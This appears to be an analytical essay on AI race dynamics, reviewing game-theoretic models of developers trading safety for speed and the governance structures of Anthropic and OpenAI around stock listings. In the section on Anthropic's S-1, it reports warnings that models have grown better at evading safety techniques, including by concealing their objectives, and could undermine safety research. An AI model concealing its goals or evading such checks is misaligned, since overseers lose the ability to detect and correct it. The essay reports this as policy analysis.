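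| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Ignorance is safest, because a team that does not know it is weak has no special reason to gamble.

When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose it leads by 0.3 and e is 0.5. If it chose a safety level s of 0.8, the second team could win with a level just under 0.5. The second team's payoff would then be almost 0.5, compared with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if it let the leader win. If the leader chose s = 0.6, the second team would have to go below 0.3 to win, and its payoff would be less than the 0.3 it gets from losing. The leader therefore chooses 0.6, which is its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.1, it would choose 0.2.

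This result is a reason to track the gap between the top developers. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon were one point apart on the Intelligence Index. If such scores reflect real capability, the model implies that neither developer could put much effort into safety without risking falling behind.

Adding teams raises the risk in every column of the table, but it can lower the risk for parameter values the table doesn't include. When µ = 5, e = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

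The model assumes that precautions have no drawback except slowing a team relative to its rivals. A team without rivals would therefore choose complete safety. A real monopolist would still save money and earn revenue sooner by testing less, so the model's favorable result for monopoly comes largely from this assumption.

### Two rivals or many

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes that every developer ends up with a product. In the model, looser restrictions make a product stronger and improve its developer's chance of winning the prize, but if any developer's restrictions are looser than some unknown threshold, all developers suffer a catastrophe.

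In equilibrium, all developers choose the same restrictions, because a developer stricter than the rest could relax its restrictions and gain sales without adding to the danger. The developer that most wants to win determines how loose the shared restrictions are. Complete recklessness is always a possible equilibrium, because a careful company among reckless ones gives up sales without making anybody safer.

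Polborn concludes that two competitors are the worst case, and that more of them reduce recklessness. With many competitors, a slightly stronger product is less likely to change who wins. The pull toward looser restrictions is proportional to

(N − 1)π ÷ [N(N + π)],

where N is the number of developers and π is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe. Putting in numbers shows that the conclusion depends on π:

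| Value of winning ÷ loss from catastrophe | 2 developers | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.533 |

Competition between two rivals is the worst case only if a developer would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning. That is plausible if the people in charge think of a catastrophe as their own death. If they think of it as bankruptcy, the gain from winning could be several times larger than the loss, and a third rival would make matters worse.

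A year later, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion about adding competitors. They study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

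In the model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they also keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. This can be rational, as in an invented example where AGI has a 40% chance of ending in a disaster that costs every firm $20 billion, and otherwise earns the winner $10 billion. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose $2 billion, so it would prefer that nobody build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose $8 billion, while one that joins with an even chance of winning expects to lose $5 billion.

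This logic could explain why some chief executives warn about AI while building it. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support industry-wide rules because shared limits ease the pressure on each firm. So a company's call for regulation is not good evidence that it would be careful without regulation.

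The critical number of firms also matters when interpreting news about cash and computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer. When there are few firms, more resources can also lower the risk because firms spend some of them on safety, but above the critical number they raise it.

The two models differ mainly in what resources a new competitor brings. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find more danger when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms. That assumption does not fit SpaceX and Amazon well, because they brought their own money to AI. But chips have been scarce, so a new developer may still take some computing power from the others.

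### Estimating the pressure to race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the competitive pressure. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI models more capable. Faster research leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

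A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. In this formula, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, the baseline numbers give:

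| Reason not to wait another month | Required reduction in danger, per month |
| --- | --- |
| Money is worth more sooner | 0.25% |
| Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds | 0.50% |
| A head start improves the odds of winning | 7.5% |
| Total | 8.25% |

(These are reductions in cumulative hazard, which are close to reductions in the probability of catastrophe only when the probability is small.)

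If one rule set the same pace for every lab, the hurdle would be only the first 0.25%. Nobody could gain a head start, and the labs would count all the danger to the industry. A single lab has the same hurdle, since the formula reduces to r when N is 1. The consequences are large:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
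| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 18 months and 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that three racing labs put half of their computing power into research, and chooses κ to match. The 7.5% is the part that the other two reasons cannot explain, so it is neither a forecast nor a measurement of how strongly real companies compete.

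It is also uncertain how much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule comes from the contest for the prize, and how much from labs ignoring some of the danger their research adds. Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap, but removing it when each lab already counts all the danger it adds closes only 39%. The two causes reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to any private gain from speed. The average of the two estimates is 65%, which falls to 44% when Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

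In this model, reducing the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. Company valuations are a poor measure of this prize, because all the leading developers can be worth a great deal at once. A better measure would be how much more the first company earns than the second. A head start is worth less if customers can easily switch to an AI model released later, so easy switching may make the race less intense even as it makes competition for customers fiercer.

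A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk only slightly. If one of the three labs slows to the common-rule pace, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. Requiring more safety work also has a limited effect. If every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs put all the rest into research, and the risk is still 54%.

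In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if they all published their capability research immediately, because none could then get ahead. Actual releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can use them too.

In Gan's model, labs earn nothing from customers during the race. The model therefore leaves out the sales a lab would lose by releasing late and the sales it would lose if its product failed.

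### When rivals can restrain each other

In the models so far, each company chooses once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time and react to each other. A disaster is possible only when AI capabilities exceed a steadily rising safety threshold, and it would end both firms' profits.

Take an invented case in which safety advances at half of full development speed. A year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 60% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 40%. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by

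(60% − 40%) × ½ = 10% a year.

If the disaster risk from running ahead of safety is constant and below 10% a year, both firms race, and both are better off than if they kept pace with safety. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 60% × ½ = 30% a year. Once the risk exceeds 30%, slowing down is the better choice even if the rival keeps racing, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 10% and 30%, both firms would prefer to keep pace with safety, but each races if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on their expectations.

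Stronger rivalry can make restraint easier here. If a rival's progress lowered profit at a rate of 50% instead of 40%, racing together would add only 5% a year, and the firms could sustain a safe pace at any risk above 5%.

How long progress stays hidden matters most when the risk is moderate. In the invented case, with profits discounted at 30% a year and a disaster risk of 11% a year, restraint can last only if a rival's progress becomes visible within about three months. At a risk of 20%, the delay can be almost three years, and at 30% or more it can be any length.

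Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it can make restraint possible. A team that chooses only once can use the information only to decide how far to cut its precautions, but firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to detect cheating and respond. Developers release models every few weeks, which is closer to repeated competition. If that comparison holds, disclosures such as the pretraining records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are more likely to help than to harm.

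In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that cannot restart once they stop. A firm continues as long as the percentage gain in profit from another step exceeds the disaster risk that step adds. A rival never lowers the return on another step and may raise it, so two competing firms never stop before a monopolist would.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition pushes them only a limited distance past that point. If detection is slow, stopping first puts a firm at a disadvantage, and both may continue until disaster strikes. If firms think their rival is likely enough never to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

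A rival can also make a company more cautious. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. However, firms deploy too early when being first brings a large advantage, and premature deployment becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike.

### An experiment with a simulated race

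People may not behave like the rational companies in models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, and games lasted nine rounds on average.

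The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. Unsafe also earned more in each round. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% that varied between groups. The rules imply these average earnings over nine rounds:

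| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe did slightly better than two who always chose Safe, so frequent Unsafe play in that group is not evidence that competition led people to a bad outcome.

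The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses, and the data supported none of them. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. A separate test of players' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. Its clearest result is that players copied each other. If a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. For a player who otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that raises the chance to about 65%.

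The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and a similar one that ignored players' first-round choices was not significant (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, each step ahead instead raised the estimated odds by about 19%.

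Players who were behind may also have taken risks because of the game's rules. Only a winner or tied player could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect the higher Unsafe earnings in each round without any risk. Real developers that are behind still face a risk, because releasing a dangerous model can ruin a company whatever its rank.

The experiment also held competition constant, with one rival and the same prize for every player, so it cannot show that closer competition makes people less careful. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players were language models, whose choices were more extreme than people's.

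The copying result seems the most useful evidence about companies, because it suggests that one developer's visible shortcut could lead others to follow. But companies have boards, lawyers and regulators to answer to and reputations to protect, and they make decisions over years with far more at stake, so the size of the effect among online participants is weak evidence of its size among companies.

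### Customers, liability and secure leaders

Most of these models don't account for how expensive accidents are for the company that causes them, which is an ordinary reason for caution. Competition can make accidents more expensive because customers can switch to a rival, which a monopolist's customers can't do. About half of the businesses on Ramp that pay for AI already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they could quickly move their work after a serious failure.

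Suppose a month of extra testing costs a developer $300 million in delayed sales and reduces the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 1%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Situation | Cost of an accident to the developer | Expected saving from testing | Cost of testing | Worth testing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers can leave after an accident | $10bn | $400m | $300m | Yes |
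| Customers have no alternative | $5bn | $200m | $300m | No |
| Customers can leave, and rivals also win sales during the delay | $10bn | $400m | $500m | No |

Closer competition makes developers lose more from an accident, but also from delaying a release, so its overall effect on testing depends on which loss grows more. Competition is more likely to encourage care when customers can judge reliability themselves, for example by noticing that a coding agent has deleted their files, but they have much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a model from helping a stranger build a weapon.

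Legal liability can fill some of that gap by making the developer pay for harm to others. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that consider only their own profits, and point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also considered losses to society. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $1.5 trillion causes a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion, it loses at most $1.5 trillion. A 1% chance of that disaster therefore has an expected cost of at most $15 billion to the company, compared with $100 billion to the world.

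A leader without close rivals may be careless for the same reasons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists corporate indifference separately from race dynamics among the factors that make AI more dangerous, since companies may accept known risks when profits are at stake. A monopolist has more time for safety work, but these models don't show that it would use the time to protect people outside the company.

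### Would a more concentrated market be safer?

The models give different answers, partly because some of them compare two firms with one and others compare several with two:

| Model | What to watch | Would fewer developers be safer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Number of teams, the leader's margin, size of the prize | Usually, though not when skill matters most and capabilities are private |
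| Polborn | Size of the prize compared with the loss | One is safer than two, but two can be worse than three |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Number of firms, resources per firm | Yes, with a fixed pool of resources |
| Gan | Number of labs, size of the prize, value of a head start | Yes, in the cases calculated |
| Fudenberg and Koh, firms that can change speed | Delay before progress becomes visible | No answer, since the model always has two firms |
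| Fudenberg and Koh, firms that stop for good | How fast rivals learn of a stop, trust | One stops no later than two |
| Choi and colleagues | Advantage of being first, similarity of technology | Depends on whether firms rush to be first or wait to learn |

The case for a single developer is therefore stronger than the case for reducing the number of developers from five to three or from three to two. But the case for a single developer rests on models that omit both harm to outsiders and the ability of customers to go elsewhere, which are two of the main reasons to distrust a monopolist.

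The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is a poor guide to any of this. Two equal companies score 5,000, while three with market shares of 60%, 20% and 20% score 4,400. The second market is less concentrated, but its leader is much further ahead and, in the public-information version of the basic model, could afford more caution. (This assumes that market shares reflect capability, which they do only loosely.)

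A merger can also reduce the number of rivals while narrowing the gap between them, and these changes can have opposite effects on safety. Suppose three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, and the two smaller ones merge. The index rises from 3,800 to 5,000 and the race has one fewer company, which is safer in Gan's model. But the leader now has a rival with an equal market share. If the merged company also matches the leader's technology, the leader loses the advantage that let it be careful.

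A common limit on the pace of research could reduce the pressure without a merger. Gan finds that a limit binding all three labs would lower the risk far more than removing one of them. Such a limit would raise its own problem under competition law, because rivals would be agreeing not to outdo each other. Gan suggests that the law could treat agreements on safety standards and research pace differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not show that an exemption would be harmless.

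## How investors and a listing can reach a release decision

A developer's executives, directors, staff and shareholders may disagree about when to release a model, although the race models treat each developer as a single decision-maker. Executives normally decide, but investors can influence them by changing what they can afford, what they stand to gain or whether they keep their jobs.

| Route | Who acts | What they can do | What weakens it |
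| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New funding | Investors in a funding round or share sale | Refuse to invest, or offer a lower price | Cash the company already has |
| Quarterly results | Fund managers and traders | Sell their shares | A lower share price removes nobody from office |
| Pay in shares | Staff | Leave, or ask for cash instead | Staff who care more about safety than the price |
| Shareholder votes | Shareholders | Elect directors, pass resolutions | Special shares held by founders or a trust |
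| Lawsuits | Shareholders | Seek damages or a court order | Judges' reluctance to second-guess directors |
| Computing contracts | Suppliers | Demand payment on schedule | Cash, and the right to cancel |

Any of these can also favor caution. A fund that expects an accident to cost more than a delay has reason to sell its shares when a company seems to be rushing a release.

Funding matters most to a company that will soon need more. OpenAI's cash would last about two to three years at its recent rate of spending, and it has been trying to raise another $20 billion. An investor in such a round can influence a release decision without mentioning safety, just by asking when the next model will ship and offering less if the answer is vague. Anthropic can draw on about $264 billion and could go years without raising more.

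A delay's direct cost is small compared with that sum. Suppose Anthropic's revenue would grow from October's run rate of $81 billion by 10% a month with a new model and not at all without it. A three-month delay would then cut revenue over those months from $24.6 billion to $20.3 billion. The $4.3 billion difference is less than 2% of what Anthropic can draw on, but it is more than seven times its third-quarter operating loss, and analysts would notice. If the shares then fell by 5% from their listing price, shareholders would lose about $75 billion on paper.

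Anthropic would not have to pay that $75 billion, but its staff and founders own some of the shares. If the price fell by a third, the company would have to issue 50% more shares to give a new employee stock worth the same amount. The seven founders each own about 240 million shares, worth almost $20 billion at the listing price (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A 10% fall would cost each of them about $2 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so they would lose only about $400 million of what they plan to keep. They may still care about the rest, since a lower price would also reduce the value of their donations.

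Computing bills create pressure to release a model even if no investor pushes for it. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, or about $5.8 billion a month, whether or not it has a new model to sell. Most of the shares that Google and Amazon own in Anthropic carry no votes, but both companies have other leverage because they supply it with scarce chips. If they used that leverage, they could lose one of their largest customers.

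### What changed when Anthropic listed

Going public gave outside investors fewer formal powers over Anthropic and exposed the company to their opinions every day.

| | Before the listing | After the listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors' place on the board | One director elected by holders of preferred shares | No reserved seat |
| Founders' special votes | None | 50.1% of general votes |
| Who sets the share price | A few investors, every few months | The market, every trading day |
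| Financial information | Leaks and announcements | Quarterly and annual reports |
| Stake needed to sue over the public benefit duty | 2% of the shares, or $30 billion at the listing price | $2 million |

Private investors often have rights that the public never sees. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the company just before its listing, reports that earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required either 61% of the directors or the preferred shareholders' director to approve certain matters. A confidential agreement listed those matters. In October 2026, some new share issues would still have triggered protections for existing investors if that director objected.

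Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until the company prepared to list. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The founders needed existing shareholders to agree, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Private investors could therefore have refused, but they gave up influence that later buyers could not get back. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, owned only about 2% of Anthropic, one of the smallest stakes in recent decades for a founder-chief executive taking a company public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. With ordinary shares alone, he and the other founders could easily have lost a vote.

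### Who votes on what

Anthropic has five classes of shares:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but at most 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
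| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

If every Class A holder backed a resolution for faster releases and the founders opposed it, the resolution would fail by 49.9% to 50.1%. Selling more Class A shares would not change that.

Public shareholders could win a vote if the founders disagreed. When a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of Class A votes favored a resolution, it would pass with 60% of the total. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders in their joint company has been below three for 90 days. After that, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Shareholders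 could replace only about a third of the board each year, and the trust would still choose the majority.

Terms like these seem to have deterred few investors. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one share class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that special voting rights improved results, because founders of the most promising companies can demand them more easily.

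The trust is the unusual part. Five trustees without a financial interest in Anthropic choose four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to have the right incentives at moments when its decisions would reach far beyond Anthropic. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. In late October, four of the five seats were filled:

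- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body, and the trustees' careers fit that description. Trustees with this background may be good at resisting a chief executive, but they would probably depend on others, including Anthropic's own staff, to tell them whether a particular model was dangerous.

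### Who could order a delay, or stop one

If Anthropic's executives want to delay a model, public shareholders have almost no way to stop them. These shareholders cannot win a vote without the founders, and even the founders control only the three directors whom the trust does not choose. A lawsuit would face the obstacles described below.

It is harder to establish who could impose a delay that the executives oppose. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus for the board to make such a decision. Even without one, a board can normally overrule its chief executive. The trust cannot do so directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's S-1, the trustees have no authority over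 daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them, and the directors could then order a delay or dismiss the chief executive.

This may also explain a Wall Street Journal report, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), that the trust could block major decisions under undisclosed terms. loops found that Anthropic has to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Advance notice would give the trust time to act through its directors.

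A vacant seat can undo the trust's majority. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties, so he would have decided if the board had split along those lines over a release.

The trust can be overruled, but the conditions for doing so have never been easy to find. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Shortly before the listing, loops found no such power in the charter and concluded that it had to be in the trust's agreement, which was not public. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

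Employees' Class E votes carry no financial stake, but employees are paid in shares, so many would gain or lose a great deal from a change in the share price. Investors who cannot vote out the trust could therefore influence the people who can. Employees could also use their votes to protect the trust from the founders, and many joined Anthropic because of its safety aims.

OpenAI's experience in 2023 is a reason to doubt that formal powers are enough. The board had an undisputed right to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, and did so on November 17, but it took him back four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The episode doesn't show what would happen in a dispute over a dangerous model, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern, had led to the dismissal.

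A company can also commit itself in advance. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models advanced faster than the necessary safeguards. Anthropic was then worth about $4 billion, so a pause that reduced its value by 10% would have cost shareholders $400 million. The same percentage drop at the listing price would cost them $150 billion. Anthropic can rewrite its own policy, so the strength of the commitment depends on the people who would have to approve a change.

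### What the law requires of directors

The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests, other people's interests and the company's public benefit, but Delaware law does not assign weights to the three. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Suppose a delay would cost shareholders $5 billion and somewhat reduce the chance of a serious accident. Under section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in weighing the two. Directors could probably defend either choice in court, so the duty makes a costly delay easier to justify but will seldom require one.

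Only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to balance the public's interests. Under Section 367, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. Many funds and some individuals can meet that threshold, including people who want more caution. Someone harmed by Claude can still sue over the injury itself.

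Directors of ordinary companies have broad freedom to delay a product, because judges rarely overturn an informed business decision and avoiding a disaster is in shareholders' interests. But directors do not have to consider harm that doesn't affect the company. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should have considered how its conduct damaged investors' holdings in other companies. A Delaware court dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that particular company.

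Shareholders can also sue when directors fail to monitor a central safety risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed such a suit against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million in 2021. These cases give an AI developer's board good reason to have a safety committee that meets and keeps records. Anthropic has a safety committee, and its members in October were Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. The legal test is whether directors made a good-faith effort to monitor the risk, so a board can pass it and still approve a dangerous release.

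### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic warns in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Several of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to judge its own models. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its safety research, so a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer did not intend) could undermine that work or the training of later models. Anthropic reports that models have got better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". It also warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic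 accident.

These admissions matter for release decisions because if tests become less reliable, a developer must either take more time or be more willing to release a model it does not fully understand. Anthropic acknowledges that safeguards can delay releases and that rivals may gain as a result, but the filing does not commit it to accepting a particular loss of revenue.

The filing does describe one costly refusal, in which Anthropic would not let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic tells investors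 that the dispute could make other customers delay purchases. The case is good evidence that its leaders will give up some revenue on principle. But it happened before the listing and concerned how customers could use existing models, not when to release a new one.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing presents harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks compiled with Oxfam. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" covering harms to other people, as well as who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

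Part of this objection is to the form, in which the regulator requires companies to describe the risks of owning their shares rather than the harms their products could cause. But Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation to give shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. Chakravorti's complaint that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results is harder to answer, since the company is free to include results.

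Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly, he writes, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He expects that, unless the rest of the industry joins in, Anthropic will carry out only one of its proposals for slowing AI development, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

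Nolan found the filing's warnings extraordinary, while Mowshowitz found them muted. The length of a risk section is poor evidence for either view, because lawyers include every risk they can think of. A shareholder who was warned about a danger has a weaker legal case after it happens. The filing contains little about what Anthropic would give up to avoid a catastrophe, which would be much more informative. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on its governance plans and has not published a detailed reply to either critic.

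### OpenAI and the companies controlled by their founders

OpenAI gives a nonprofit more direct power over releases than Anthropic gives its trust. OpenAI's commercial business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports.

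Normally, an internal advisory group assesses the risks of a new model, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether it is safe enough. That decision stands unless the committee intervenes. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. But many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board.

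The foundation also has a large financial interest. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, the foundation's stake would be worth about $325 billion, and a 10% fall would cost it $32.5 billion that it could have spent on charitable work. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees have no comparable stake. However, a public official can hold OpenAI to its agreement, while Anthropic's structure depends mainly on private parties.

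| Company | Who controls the votes | Who besides management could halt a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Founders on general matters, the trust for most directors | The board |
| OpenAI | The foundation, for all directors | The foundation's safety committee, or the board |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half the votes | The board, which the two founders can largely replace |
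| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, through special shares | The board, over which Musk has great influence |

(Webull gives Meta's percentage and describes Musk's special shares.)

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have listed their shares without giving public shareholders control. Their founders can therefore overrule investors, whether investors want a model released sooner or held back. None of the three has a separate body with the power to intervene on the public's behalf, like OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust. Alphabet and Meta can more easily afford to delay a model because they still earn advertising revenue in the meantime.

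OpenAI plans to list in 2027, although it said in June 2026 that a listing might be some way off, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It needs money more than Anthropic did at its own listing. The pressure to release a model will probably be greatest before OpenAI lists, when it will want strong quarterly figures and a successful new model to show investors. Once it has their money, it could wait longer before a release.

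### Do listed companies act more short-term?

Research on other industries gives mixed answers. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project to meet one, even if the company lost some value. 78% said they would sacrifice value for smoother earnings. The choices were hypothetical, but the executives had little reason to make themselves look worse than they were.

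Applied to AI, the results could mean that short-term pressure shortens testing while also slowing the development of more dangerous models. An executive worried about this quarter's profit has reason to release a finished model early. The same executive could also save money by postponing the training of the next one, and Anthropic spends far more on developing models than on serving customers.

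In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested about 6.8% of their assets each year, and the listed ones 3.7%. Listed companies also responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings. The comparison cannot rule out that other differences between listed and private companies explain these results.

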